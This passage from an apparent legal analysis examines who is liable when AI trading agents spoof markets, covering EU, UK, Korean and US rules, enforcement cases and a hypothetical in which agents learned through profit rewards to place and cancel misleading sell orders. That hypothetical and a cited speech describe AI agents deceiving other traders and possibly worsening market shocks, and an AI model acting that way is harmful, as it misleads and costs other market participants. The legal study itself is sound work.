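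Company D complicates the *Quoine* approach. D built the model and had seen the pattern before A traded, so the programmer had relevant knowledge. But Boonen, the programmer in *Quoine*, was on B2C2's side of the trade, so the court didn't have to decide whether a trading firm is responsible for what an outside supplier knows. Collective knowledge doesn't settle that question either, since it combines the knowledge of people within one organization. It would be more useful against Firm B if one employee saw the exchange's alerts and another knew how the agent was making money.

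US courts would probably not accept that A had the agent's intent, because they still look for a company's state of mind in the people who work for it. The replay would be more useful for judging A's testing. If a careful firm would have run it before letting the agent trade, A was careless not to, but carelessness isn't enough to establish spoofing.

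## Rules that judge the effect and not the intent

Under the EU's main rule against market manipulation, a breach depends on what conduct does or is likely to do, regardless of intent. A firm can therefore break the rule without even being careless.

Suppose two firms each show 200 contracts for sale at $100.03, keep a small order to buy at $99.98, and withdraw the large order whenever buyers come near it. A trader planned this at the first firm, while an agent at the second learned it by being rewarded for profit, and nobody noticed. The trader is guilty under the US anti-spoofing provision, but the second firm has probably not spoofed. An effect-based rule treats both firms the same because other traders saw the same misleading order book.

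### What the EU regulation prohibits

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation, formally *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), defines manipulation in Article 12. The part that matters most for trading agents covers any transaction, order or other behavior that does either of two things:

- gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals about the supply of, demand for or price of a financial instrument
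- secures, or is likely to secure, its price at "an abnormal or artificial level"

Neither test mentions intent. The omission looks deliberate, because the same article says that someone who spreads false information breaks the rule only if they knew, or ought to have known, that it was false. Because the rule also covers conduct that is "likely" to give misleading signals, a regulator who relies on that test doesn't have to prove that the price moved, which experts still dispute in Sarao's case.

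Article 12 then gives examples, one of which expressly includes algorithmic and high-frequency trading. Under that example, placing, changing or cancelling orders counts as manipulation if it has one of the effects above (or affects the price through deception) and does so through orders that do, or are likely to do, one of three things: disrupt or delay the exchange's trading system; make it harder for others to identify genuine orders, for instance by overloading the order book; or create a misleading signal, in particular by starting or worsening a trend.

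A "false" signal is hard to define because a resting order is a real offer that anyone can accept. The usual answer is that the signal is false if the trader doesn't want the order to trade, which makes the test depend on intent again. The EU's own detailed list of manipulative practices describes layering and spoofing partly in those terms. But a regulator can also judge the signal by conduct. An order that the agent withdraws whenever somebody is about to accept it offers much less than it appears to, whether or not any person wanted that. The regulation's indicators of manipulation support this approach, since they include orders that change how the order book looks and disappear before they trade.

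A firm has a defense to the two main tests if it proves that it acted for legitimate reasons and in line with an accepted market practice, meaning one that a national regulator has approved. Regulators have approved very few, mostly arrangements in which a broker supports trading in a company's shares. An ordinary high-frequency firm therefore can't count on this defense and will usually argue instead that its signals weren't misleading.

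Learning agents also make the first half of the defense harder to establish. If nobody can work out why an agent placed an order, the firm will struggle to show that the reason was legitimate. In a US spoofing case, the same problem would make the case harder for the prosecutor, who has to prove intent.

These rules cover administrative breaches, which lead to fines and bans. A companion directive, also from 2014, requires EU countries to make manipulation a crime at least when it is serious and intentional. So a firm whose agent learned to spoof might face a large fine without anyone there facing prison. Individuals can still be liable for the administrative breach if they took part in the company's decision to carry out the activity, though national law governs how. It isn't obvious that an engineer who approved an agent took part in a decision to place orders that the agent chose months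 later.

EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, lists the regulation as in force and dates its latest consolidated version June 5, 2026. The recent amendments mainly concern when companies must publish inside information, and they don't add an intent requirement to Article 12.

### What British courts made of purpose

The UK kept its own version of the regulation after leaving the EU. English courts had already dealt with the question of purpose under similar tests in an earlier statute, the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000.

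The clearest ruling on whether market abuse requires intent came in *Winterflood Securities Ltd & Ors v The Financial Services Authority* (2010). The regulator accused Winterflood, a market maker, and two of its traders of helping a scheme to push up the share price of FEI, a small company. When the London Stock Exchange suspended trading in FEI in July 2004, clients of the broker SP Bell were left owing over £9 million that neither they nor the broker could pay. The Court of Appeal rejected Winterflood's argument that it could have committed market abuse only if its purpose had been to mislead or distort the market.

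Swift Trade, a Canadian firm, tested how far responsibility extends when somebody else's system places the orders. It traded contracts for difference, which pay out according to the movement of a share price without the trader ever owning the share. The firms that sold it these contracts hedged by placing matching orders for the shares in London, and Swift Trade used this to layer the order book. In *7722656 Canada INC formerly Swift Trade and Peter Beck*, the Upper Tribunal found that Swift Trade had manipulated share prices, and held that its contracts were close enough to the shares for the ban to apply. The Court of Appeal dismissed the appeal in *7722656 Canada Inc & Anor v The Financial Conduct Authority & Ors* (2013). According to the FCA's *Statement regarding Swift Trade Court of Appeal judgment*, the judges split two to one on a narrower issue, the firm's legal status. (The FCA,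 or Financial Conduct Authority, is the UK regulator; it replaced the Financial Services Authority in 2013.)

So a firm can't escape responsibility by routing its orders through another company's software. But Swift Trade knew that its contracts would produce orders in the shares. A firm that didn't know what its agent was doing could cite that difference to argue that the conduct wasn't its own. It couldn't defend itself by showing that it had no manipulative purpose, because purpose was not required.

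The traders in *The Financial Conduct Authority v Da Vinci Invest Ltd* (2015) used the same kind of contract. The National Law Review's *The Legal and Economic Implications from Recent UK Spoofing Cases* describes how they placed large orders near the best price and small orders that improved it, traded on the other side once the price had moved, then cancelled their orders and repeated the process in the opposite direction. The price rose and fell with their orders in a sawtooth pattern. Investigators counted 1,862 suspicious incidents, which accounted for about 83% of the defendants' orders and 97% of their gross profit. The High Court agreed that the trading had created a false or misleading impression and imposed penalties totalling £7.57 million on the FCA's figures, ranging from £290,000 for one trader to £5 million for a company called Mineworld.

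In a civil case of this kind, the regulator has to prove only that there was a misleading impression, whatever the trader intended. A criminal prosecutor in the UK must also prove some element of intent.

US and UK authorities applied the two approaches to the same trader, Michael Coscia, who traded using computer programs. US prosecutors needed evidence of his intent, which included testimony from his programmer. The UK's FCA fined him £597,993 over his trading on ICE's European exchange, though it conceded that the trading had "no significant impact" on prices. For the FCA, it was enough that his large orders gave a false impression of how much others wanted to trade. Those orders typically made up more than 75% of all orders within five price steps of the best price.

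The FCA called Coscia's conduct deliberate, and the Swift Trade and Da Vinci defendants also layered orders on purpose. Winterflood comes closest to a precedent for an agent that nobody told to mislead, but even in that case people chose the trades. British law probably covers a learned spoofing strategy, but no court in these cases had to apply it to one.

### Korea's offense of disturbing market order

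South Korea added an effect-based offense to its older manipulation laws in July 2015. It covers trading that is less serious than traditional manipulation but still undermines the market. By early 2023, Citadel Securities, a US company, was the only high-frequency firm that Korean regulators had fined under it.

The regulator's statement, the FSC's *SFC Imposes Penalty Surcharge on Overseas-based Financial Investment Entity for Market Disturbance* (2023), doesn't name the firm, but Reuters' *S.Korea fines Citadel Securities for stock algorithm trading breaches* (2023) identifies it as Citadel Securities. The fine was 11.88 billion won, then about $9.7 million, for trading in 264 stocks between October 2017 and May 2018. The firm's algorithm repeatedly bought everything on offer at the best price, then placed a higher bid where there had been none, and cancelled it. In one case in May 2018,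 it sent 34 buy orders for one stock in about a minute. Nineteen of them took the best offers and 15 filled gaps between the best bid and offer, and the price rose about 3.5%.

Many of the orders were meant to trade at once and did, so this was not spoofing in the ordinary sense. The regulator relied instead on likely effects. It found that the orders were likely to change prices artificially and could make other investors think a stock was in heavy demand. It also complained that the firm hadn't considered the particular features of Korean markets enough and hadn't handed over its source code. Those complaints are about care and cooperation, so even this effect-based decision was partly about how the firm had behaved.

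Citadel Securities sued and won in a lower court, as Park (2026) reported in April in *Financial regulator's sanctions tested by mounting wave of courtroom battles*. The regulators have appealed, and the ruling may not last, because they won two short-selling cases on appeal after losing them at the same stage. Still, the case has not been an easy win for the regulators, even though the rule does not require intent. Hwang Suk-jin, a professor whom Park interviewed, thinks Korean regulators lack the evidence and legal precision to defend their larger fines and need to establish intent, responsibility and causation with more care.

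Since October 2025, a firm that disturbs market order can expect to pay a penalty of 100% to 150% of its unfair profits, up from a minimum of 50%, according to the FSC's *Government Approves Capital Market Rule Changes to Strengthen Response against Unfair Trading* (2025).

### A narrow US rule that needs no intent

US futures law also has a ban that doesn't require intent. It forbids "violating" bids and offers, which means buying above the lowest available offer or selling below the highest available bid. In the example order book at the start, where the lowest offer was $100.01, someone who bought from another seller at $100.02 while contracts were still available at $100.01 would break the rule. In its 2013 guidance, the CFTC interprets the ban as applying whatever the trader's reason.

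This rule would rarely catch a trading agent. On most electronic exchanges, the computer matches each order with the best price first, so an agent can't skip the cheapest seller. An agent may buy every offer in turn, from the cheapest upward. The rule matters mainly where people arrange trades themselves.

The ban on buying when a cheaper offer is available shows that Congress was willing to drop the intent requirement when it could describe the forbidden act exactly. A trader can check for a cheaper offer, but nobody can check in the same way whether an order is "likely to mislead".

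| Rule | What the authority must show | Must anyone have intended it? |
|---|---|---|
| US anti-spoofing provision | An order that the trader meant to cancel before it traded | Yes |
| US ban on violating bids and offers | A trade at a worse price than the best one available | No |
| EU Article 12, misleading signals | Orders likely to mislead others about supply, demand or price | No |
| Korean market-order offense, as applied in 2023 | Orders likely to distort prices or mislead investors | No |
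| Manipulation as a crime under the EU directive | Serious manipulation | Yes |

### Would honest market makers break the rule?

High-frequency market makers cancel most of their orders, so a rule that treated cancellation as a misleading signal would put them out of business. But their orders usually affect the order book quite differently from a spoofer's.

The example book had an imbalance of +0.09, with buyers bidding for 12 contracts and sellers offering 10 at the best prices. If a market maker adds 50 contracts to each side, the imbalance becomes (62 − 60) / (62 + 60), or about +0.02. A spoofer who adds 50 only to the sell side changes it to (12 − 60) / (12 + 60), or about −0.67. The market maker might cancel as often as the spoofer while barely changing the apparent balance of buyers and sellers.

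The harder case is an honest trader who is only buying or only selling. A fund with a large holding to sell may show a big sell order and withdraw it when news arrives. Its order tilts the order book as much as a spoofer's does, but accurately, because the fund really wants to sell. A regulator could tell the two apart by checking what happens when buyers approach, since the fund's order would usually trade, while a spoofing agent would usually cancel. This comparison needs many orders to be reliable, and it would sometimes misjudge a trader who had changed their mind.

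The objection that vague rules discourage useful trading is stronger. Market makers who can't tell which cancellations might lead to a fine may quote less, as they might under Ayres and Balkin's proposal. In the Korean case, for example, the firm bought aggressively with orders that really traded. This is ordinary in many markets, so a foreign firm would have struggled to know in advance that the Korean regulator would call the method "generally unaccepted". It is difficult to measure how much trading such rules prevent, because EU, Korean and US markets differ in many other ways.

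### Is it fair to punish a firm that meant no harm?

The EU regulation requires national regulators to have the power to fine companies for manipulation, with a maximum fine of at least €15 million or 15% of annual turnover. In *Grande Stevens v. Italy* (2014), the European Court of Human Rights treated Italian fines for market manipulation as criminal, although they were classified as administrative under Italian law. Fines this large seem to imply blame, and a firm that tested its agent properly may not deserve blame.

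The best reply is that fault still counts when regulators set the penalty. EU regulators must consider how responsible the firm was, along with the gravity of the breach, the firm's profit, other people's losses and the firm's cooperation. A careful firm might only have to stop the conduct and give up its gains. That is easier to justify than a €15 million fine, since the firm has no good claim to money its agent made by misleading people. The label "manipulation" would still damage the firm's reputation, though, and the regulation doesn't guarantee leniency.

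The legal scholar Gina-Gail Fletcher raises the opposite concern in *Deterring Algorithmic Manipulation* (2021). Punishment deters people only if they expect to be punished when they do harm. If the law requires intent, algorithms can damage a market without anyone being held responsible, and this problem grows as algorithms become more autonomous. She would put more weight on the harm that trading causes.

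Her argument is persuasive about learning agents, and not only because punishment is uncertain. An intent rule also gives a firm some incentive not to check its agent for misleading orders, because finding them would create evidence against the firm (although courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge). Under an effect-based rule, the firm can be liable whether or not it checks, so testing can only help. But harm alone is a poor test of manipulation. The mutual fund's sell program in May 2010 probably did far more damage than Sarao's orders, and it misled nobody. Article 12 is better here because its first test requires a misleading signal and not just a loss.

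### Why the EU rule may still fail to deter learning agents

Some researchers think even the EU's approach is too weak. In *Machine Learning, Market Manipulation, and Collusion on Capital Markets*, Azzutti and Stiehl summarize a study they wrote with the law professor Wolf-Georg Ringe. They argue that market abuse law relies on traditional concepts such as intent and causation, which may fail when an agent is autonomous and nobody can fully explain or predict its behavior.

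This argument is convincing for criminal cases and for artificial prices, where someone has to connect an agent's orders to a price. It is less convincing for misleading signals, because Article 12 requires neither intent nor proof that a price moved. A regulator with the order records can prove much of that case without knowing how the agent reached its decisions.

Misleading orders can be hard to find because the EU has many exchanges and national regulators, and an agent could place the orders on one market and profit on another. But under Article 16 of the EU rules, in the December 2024 text on EUR-Lex (2024), exchanges must report without delay any orders or cancellations that could amount to manipulation, and brokers must report suspicious orders too.

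Deterrence depends heavily on the chance of being caught. If Korea's new maximum penalty of 150% of unfair profits were the only cost of breaking the rule, a firm that gained $1 million would pay $1.5 million if caught. It would still come out ahead on average if its chance of being caught were below two-thirds. At the new minimum of 100%, it would come out ahead unless it were certain to be caught. Legal fees and lost business change these numbers, but a penalty close to the profit is a weak deterrent against conduct that is hard to detect.

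UK experience also suggests that an easier legal test doesn't produce many cases by itself. The National Law Review counted more than 40 spoofing actions in the US and more than five in the UK by about 2020. The comparison is rough because US markets are much larger.

A fine can't deter an agent directly, because an agent responds to its reward, and a penalty its owner pays two years later isn't part of that reward unless somebody adds it. In Martínez-Miranda and colleagues' simulation, raising the cost of manipulative actions removed them from the best strategy. Legal liability can have a similar result only if it leads the firm to change the agent's reward, limit its actions or stop using it. That is why Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl, in *The Regulation of AI Trading from an AI Life Cycle Perspective*, favor combining penalties after the event with rules that apply while firms design and run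 their agents.

### The running case under Article 12

If the exchange in the running case were in the EU, investigators would start with how much each party's orders changed the apparent balance of the market. They would not need to find somebody who intended to cancel the large orders.

The known facts include each party's share of the resting sell orders but not the size of the buy side. If the book showed orders to sell 1,000 contracts and buy 600, for example, buy orders would have made up 37.5% of the visible total. Without the three parties' sell orders, they would have made up 50%.

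| Party | Sell contracts shown | Rise in buyers' visible share without them | Likely result under Article 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 200 | 5.4 percentage points | Probable breach, smaller penalty |
| Firm B | 150 | 3.9 points | Probable breach, larger penalty |
| Customer U | 50 | 1.2 points | Doubtful |
| Broker K | 0 | None | No breach through orders of its own, but perhaps a failure to report U's |
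| Company D | 0 | None | Probably no breach |

Firms A and B probably broke the rule by giving misleading signals. Their agents cancelled almost all of the large sell orders and had small buy orders in place to benefit if the price fell. A's testing doesn't excuse the breach, and B's failure to act on two alerts isn't needed to prove it. Both facts would affect the penalty.

The most important missing fact is whether the agents withdrew the large orders each time buyers came close to them. If they did, the case is strong. If buyers never came close because the price was falling for other reasons, A and B could say they wanted to sell and cancelled only because the market had moved away. The small purchases would count against that explanation, since a firm that wants to sell hundreds of contracts doesn't usually buy at the same time. But a market maker does both, so investigators would also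 need to know whether the agents were quoting large orders on both sides earlier in the day.

The artificial-price test is riskier for the regulator. A 4% fall and quick recovery looks abnormal, but the defendants would argue that other sellers caused it, as experts did for Sarao. The regulator can avoid most of that dispute by relying on the misleading-signals test instead. It doesn't have to prove that the orders caused the $12 million loss, although traders who want compensation would.

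Customer U's liability is less clear. The ban applies to ordinary customers as well as firms, and U's lack of intent is no defense. But 5% of the sell side is a small signal, and U could argue that the agent's choices were Broker K's conduct. Article 12 fits Company D poorly because D showed no orders to anyone, even though it knew the most about the pattern.

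## The firm that runs the agent

A firm that deploys a trading agent may be responsible either because the law treats the agent's orders as the firm's own, or because the firm failed to control its trading systems. Regulators can fairly easily show that the orders belong to the firm, but showing a guilty state of mind behind them is much harder. They are therefore more likely to succeed with a case about the firm's controls.

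### When an employee breaks the rules

Vicarious liability is liability for someone else's wrong. Under US common law, an employer is liable for torts (civil wrongs such as negligence) that employees commit within the scope of their employment, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The rule appears in Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, taken from an influential summary of US law on people who act for others.

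The Commodity Exchange Act, the main US statute on futures, contains a similar rule that also covers breaches of the Act itself. Under the U.S. Code (1999), an act or failure by any "official, agent, or other person" acting for a firm, within the scope of their employment or office, counts as the firm's own. If a trader spoofs to earn a bigger bonus, his firm can be liable for spoofing even if his managers told him not to. Congress passed the original version of the rule in 1922.

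### Does software count as an agent?

The statute's wording suggests that "agent" does not include trading software, even though people call such software an agent. The phrase "agent, or other person" implies that an agent is a person. The statute also attributes the act to the agent as well as the firm, which makes little sense for software that nobody can sue.

General agency law also excludes software. DeMott explains in *Agency Law in Cyberspace* that an agency relationship needs two persons, one of whom agrees to act for the other and under the other's control. A program has no legal rights or duties, so the law treats it as an instrument of whoever uses it, like a typewriter or a fax machine. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law on electronic contracts, calls a program that acts without a person reviewing each step an "electronic agent," but its official commentary describes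 such a program as a tool.

This doesn't help the firm escape responsibility. If the software is the firm's tool, its orders are the firm's orders. An employer can sometimes avoid liability by showing that an employee was on a "frolic" of his own, outside the scope of his job. DeMott argues that this defense doesn't extend to a malfunctioning program, even if it fails in ways that neither its designer nor its user expected. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable after the airline's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a discount.

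The drawback of treating software as a tool is that a tool has no intent to attribute to the firm.

| What happened | Are they the firm's orders? | Whose intent could make the firm liable for spoofing? |
|---|---|---|
| An employee placed orders that he planned to cancel | Yes | The employee's |
| An agent learned to place and cancel such orders, and nobody noticed | Yes | Nobody's |
| An employee understood what the agent was doing and left it running for the profit | Yes | Possibly the employee's |

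A firm that replaces a spoofing trader with an agent that learns the same tactic can therefore make the same profit with much less risk of a spoofing charge. Davis Polk's *Agentic AI and securities law* summarizes an article in which a partner at the law firm sees a "direct collision" between such agents and laws that depend on finding out who decided what, and why. The article's title refers to a "vanishing defendant", but in trading the firm is usually still there to sue, and the missing element is intent.

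A court could try to solve this by extending the legal meaning of "agent" to cover software, but it would still have to decide that software can intend something, and the firm could then argue that the software had acted outside the scope of its assigned work. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, also oppose applying agency law directly, because the incentives and penalties that influence a human worker are a poor way to manage software. They prefer to use agency law as a list of problems for engineers to solve, partly by limiting what an agent can do through the interfaces that connect it to other systems. In trading, the deployer and its broker control much of that connection, and regulators already hold them responsible for how they manage it.

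### The market access rule

The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, in November 2010. It applies to brokers and dealers with direct access to the stock market, whether they are trading for customers or for themselves. They must have controls that are reasonably designed to:

- block orders that would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital limit
- block orders that are clearly mistaken in price or size, or that look like duplicates
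- ensure compliance with all other regulatory requirements

The firm must also document these controls and review them regularly, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule. A firm can break the rule without intending to manipulate anything. The SEC describes violations as "willful", but here the word means only that the firm knew what it was doing, not that it knew it was breaking a rule.

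### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, was the first firm to face an enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013). On August 1, 2012, its software bought and sold shares by mistake for about 45 minutes, and Knight eventually lost more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the accident to code that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier.

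Knight's router split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. An old function called Power Peg used to do this, and it stopped sending orders when a counter showed that the customer's order was complete.

1. In 2003 Knight stopped using Power Peg but left the code on its servers.
2. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the software and didn't check whether Power Peg would still stop when it should.
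3. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.
4. On August 1, customer orders that reached the eighth server switched Power Peg on. Without the counter, it kept sending orders for shares that Knight had already bought or sold.

The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

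Knight's staff could have caught the problem before the market opened. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent them 97 emails containing the error message "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

After the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw a large position building in an account with a $2 million limit, but exceeding the limit didn't block any orders. Knight also had no procedure for such an emergency. While looking for the cause, its technology team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

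The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the accident. It also criticized Knight's response to a mistake in October 2011, when a trading desk lost nearly $7.5 million by sending quotes based on test data. Knight fixed that fault without asking whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

Knight paid a $12 million penalty and had to hire an independent consultant, but did not admit or deny the SEC's findings. Most of the findings concerned missing or weak controls, but one concerned a drafting error in the chief executive's certification. He had certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, rather than that its controls complied. The SEC accepted that he hadn't noticed the difference but still found a violation.

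### Citigroup's $444 billion typing error

On May 2, 2022, a public holiday in the UK, a trader at Citigroup's London business meant to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the box for the number of index units. One unit was worth more than $7,600, so the system created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

The screen made the error hard to spot, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and large investment firms. A price feed was unavailable, so the software used a price of −1, and the field the trader checked showed a value of negative 58 million. A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader dismissed most of the warnings without reading them, which the software allowed.

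Controls that the trader couldn't override stopped $255 billion of the order. The remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm designed to sell it gradually over the day. Other controls suspended many of its orders, but the algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader noticed and cancelled the rest, 14 minutes after placing the order. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) records that an index of European shares fell just over 4% from its previous close in the first five minutes, and that Citigroup lost $48 million.

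Citigroup's New York desk had limited the total value of such orders since 2013. The same limit in London would have stopped the whole order. The team that normally monitored the algorithm was on leave, and the colleagues covering for them failed to pass on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. A separate monitoring team emailed them 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling. This was the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised on the case. The PRA found the failings "all the more egregious" because it had repeatedly told the firm that its trading controls were poor. In one earlier incident, in May 2021, a fault that had gone unnoticed for four months let the firm's order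 router send more than a million orders in half an hour, until the exchange spotted the problem and told Citigroup.

### What the penalties punished

| | Knight Capital, 2012 | Citigroup, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate cause | Old code left on one server | A number typed in the wrong box |
| Main reason for the penalty | Inadequate controls on orders, software changes and capital | Inadequate limits, testing and monitoring |
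| Firm's own loss | More than $460 million | $48 million |
| Penalty | $12 million | £61.6 million, then about $78 million |
| Penalty as a share of that loss | Less than 3% | About 160% |

Neither firm had to pay in proportion to the harm it caused other traders. Knight's trades made up more than half the volume in 37 stocks whose prices moved by over 10%, and the SEC noted that some traders got worse prices and others better ones. But in its order, the SEC did not estimate those losses or require Knight to compensate anyone. The SEC penalized Knight for its poor controls, so it could in principle have done so even if the accident had made money.

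Citigroup paid a penalty over six times as large as Knight's for a smaller accident, though it is hard to say exactly why. The cases arose in different countries, more than a decade apart. The PRA's repeated warnings counted against Citigroup, while the SEC took Knight's cooperation and repairs into account. Knight had already suffered a huge loss.

These cases are good precedents for punishing a firm that meant no harm, but they are less useful for deciding which controls a firm needs against learned spoofing. Knight and Citigroup had a strong reason to prevent mistakes that would cost them millions. A firm whose agent has learned to spoof is making money, and its orders may all be of normal size and within its capital limits, so filters for mistaken orders would not stop them. The relevant part of the market access rule is the broad duty to have controls for compliance with other rules,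 which would include monitoring for suspicious order patterns.

A firm charged with poor controls has a weak defense if it argues that its agent broke no other rule because nobody intended to spoof. The firm must have reasonably designed controls in place beforehand, when it can't know that every suspicious pattern will be innocent.

### Managers in the UK

In the UK, individual managers can also be responsible for a firm's failures. Under the senior managers regime, which began with banks in 2016, each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in that manager's area, a regulator can penalize the manager personally, but only if it proves that the manager didn't take the steps someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take. The two Citigroup notices penalize only the firm.

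In *Monsters in the deep*, a speech giving his own views, Jonathan Hall (2024), an outside member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, imagined a neural network that trades and learns to profit from other traders' behavior. It discovers that unstable markets are especially profitable, so it might make a shock worse on purpose. Hall argued that the trading manager must answer for this. Managers often rely on a simplified explanation of how a complex model works, but they chose that model over a simpler one. If the model causes harm by behaving differently from the explanation, Hall thinks the manager is responsible for the difference.

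This is persuasive because the manager had an alternative. Hall understood that some firms already used neural networks only to find trading ideas, which they then put into simpler, more predictable programs. A firm that lets the network itself trade expects to earn more that way, so it is fair to expect it to accept the extra risk.

But Hall's standard is stricter than the legal duty on senior managers. A manager who tested a model thoroughly, limited what it could do and watched it closely may have taken every reasonable step, yet the model could still do something unexpected. On Hall's view the manager must still answer for it, but a regulator would probably have no case against the manager personally. The firm might still have broken a rule, such as the EU's ban on misleading signals.

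### California's ban on blaming the AI

Since January 1, 2026, a California law known as AB 316 (Civil Code section 1714.46) has barred defendants in civil cases who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law covers designers, deployers and users.

The law removes a defense but doesn't make anyone automatically liable. Plaintiffs must still prove their case, which will often mean showing that the defendant failed to take ordinary care. According to the AGORA database of AI laws, defendants can still present evidence about causation and foreseeability and argue that someone else was partly or wholly at fault.

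Suppose a trader who lost money in a flash crash sues a firm whose agent had placed large orders and cancelled them. These are some of the arguments the firm might make:

| Argument | Does AB 316 allow it? |
|---|---|
| "The agent did it by itself, so we aren't responsible." | No |
| "The price would have fallen anyway." | Yes |
| "No reasonable firm could have foreseen that the agent would do this." | Yes |
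| "The designer knew about this and didn't tell us." | Yes |

The first and third arguments are similar. A firm whose agent learned an unexpected strategy can no longer defend itself by saying the agent acted independently, but it can use much of the same evidence to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. The published experiments on learned spoofing weaken that argument.

AB 316 probably changes little for trading firms. If the law treats software as a tool, an agent's orders were already the firm's orders, and the harder problems of causation and foreseeability remain. AB 316 also concerns harm to a plaintiff, so it doesn't help the CFTC prove spoofing. Traders who sue for negligence have a further problem, because California courts generally don't allow negligence claims for purely financial losses.

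### Recent guidance from regulators

US and UK regulators have mostly applied their existing rules to AI agents instead of writing new ones. FINRA, the brokerage self-regulator, discussed agents in its annual oversight report of December 2025. Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists risks such as agents acting without human approval or going beyond what the user wanted. For generative AI more broadly, FINRA's report discusses logging prompts and outputs, recording which model version a firm used and when, and having people check for errors. Those records would also help investigators establish what an agent was doing and who knew about it.

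According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), FINRA also warned firms against relying too heavily on automation, and expects some human oversight or quality testing when they use generative AI in supervision. FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* points out that agents lack the tacit knowledge of human employees and may be less transparent and predictable than ordinary supervision is designed for. An employee may sense that a profitable pattern of orders looks improper, but a firm can't count on its agent to do so.

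Some firms are already exploring agents that devise trading strategies and place orders, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback*. FINRA's guidance doesn't specify exactly how much supervision these agents need, but a broker that ignored the guidance would struggle to argue later that the risks were unforeseeable.

In the UK, the FCA said in 2025 that it planned no extra rules for AI and would rely on existing ones. The Citigroup notices are therefore still a useful guide to what UK regulators expect. The PRA criticized the firm for testing each system separately and never following an order through all of them. It also criticized a safety limit that the firm had loosened early in the Covid pandemic and not reviewed for more than two years.

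### Firm A's testing and Firm B's alerts

In the running case, the large sell orders belong to Firms A and B because their agents placed them. Neither firm can disown the orders by saying its agent acted alone. But no human intent is known that could be attributed to either firm, so any case against them would probably depend on how well each firm controlled its agent.

The SEC's market access rule doesn't cover futures, but if A and B are registered with the CFTC, they have a general duty to supervise their trading diligently. If the exchange were in London, UK rules would fit the case more closely, because they require a firm to test and monitor its systems properly and to stop them from contributing to a disorderly market.

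Firm A's testing helps its case but is not a complete defense. Citigroup also tested its algorithms, and the PRA found the tests inadequate. A test that only replayed old market data, for instance, could easily have missed the spoofing pattern. Firm A also needed to monitor the agent once it was trading. If it tested the agent realistically and kept monitoring it, a regulator might reasonably decide that its controls were adequate even though they failed that afternoon.

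Firm B is in a much worse position. Knight's staff overlooked emails that weren't designed as alerts, and Citigroup's staff failed to act on internal warnings during a 14-minute accident. B ignored two alerts from the exchange. If they arrived days before the crash, B had time to stop its agent and investigate, and doing nothing would be strong evidence of poor supervision and perhaps of recklessness. If both came during the six-minute fall, a human might not have been able to respond in time, and regulators would ask why B had no automatic control that could stop the agent.

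The alerts would also make it hard for B to argue in a California court that the harm was unforeseeable, at least if the alerts described the pattern of orders. A could make that argument more credibly, particularly since Company D had seen the pattern in its own tests and said nothing. Both firms could still dispute how much of the $12 million loss their orders caused.

In the UK, a senior manager responsible for B's trading could also be personally at risk. Regulators would ask whether the manager saw the alerts and, if not, whether there was a reasonable system for passing them on. A manager at A who had insisted on a realistic test would have a good answer to a similar inquiry, though Hall would still hold that manager responsible for what the agent did.

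## The company or programmer that built the agent

A designer that only supplies a trading agent places no orders and supervises no trading desk, so most of the rules that bind its customers don't apply to it. A regulator or prosecutor can still accuse it of helping a customer spoof, and people who lost money can sue it for supplying a faulty product or failing to warn about it. US authorities accused the programmer Jitesh Thakkar of helping Navinder Sarao spoof, and they mostly lost.

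### The Thakkar case

In October 2011, more than a year after the flash crash, Sarao asked Thakkar's company, Edge Financial Technologies, for a custom trading program. The program included a "Back-of-Book" function, which, as the CFTC (2018) described it, did two things to a large order:

- It kept changing the order's size by one contract. Under the exchange's matching rules, each change sent the order behind everyone else's at the same price.
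- It cancelled the order as soon as anybody traded against any part of it.

Suppose Sarao offers 600 contracts and other traders then offer 200 more at the same price. Normally a buyer who wants 50 would get them from Sarao, whose order came first. With the function on, his order drops behind the other 200, and the buyer gets the 50 from the other traders. If a larger buyer buys all 200 and one of Sarao's, the function withdraws his remaining 599.

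Sarao used the function to spoof in 2013 and made over $1 million from those trades. He had paid Edge $24,200, according to Perkins Coie's *Novel Spoofing Case Against Software Developer Ends in Mistrial* (2019).

Prosecutors charged Thakkar with conspiracy and aiding and abetting spoofing. Perkins Coie's *Bellwether Spoofing Case Goes to Trial in Chicago* (2019) notes that the Justice Department had never brought a spoofing case against someone who wasn't a trader. The department had not prosecuted Coscia's programmer because, prosecutors said, he didn't know Coscia intended any wrongdoing.

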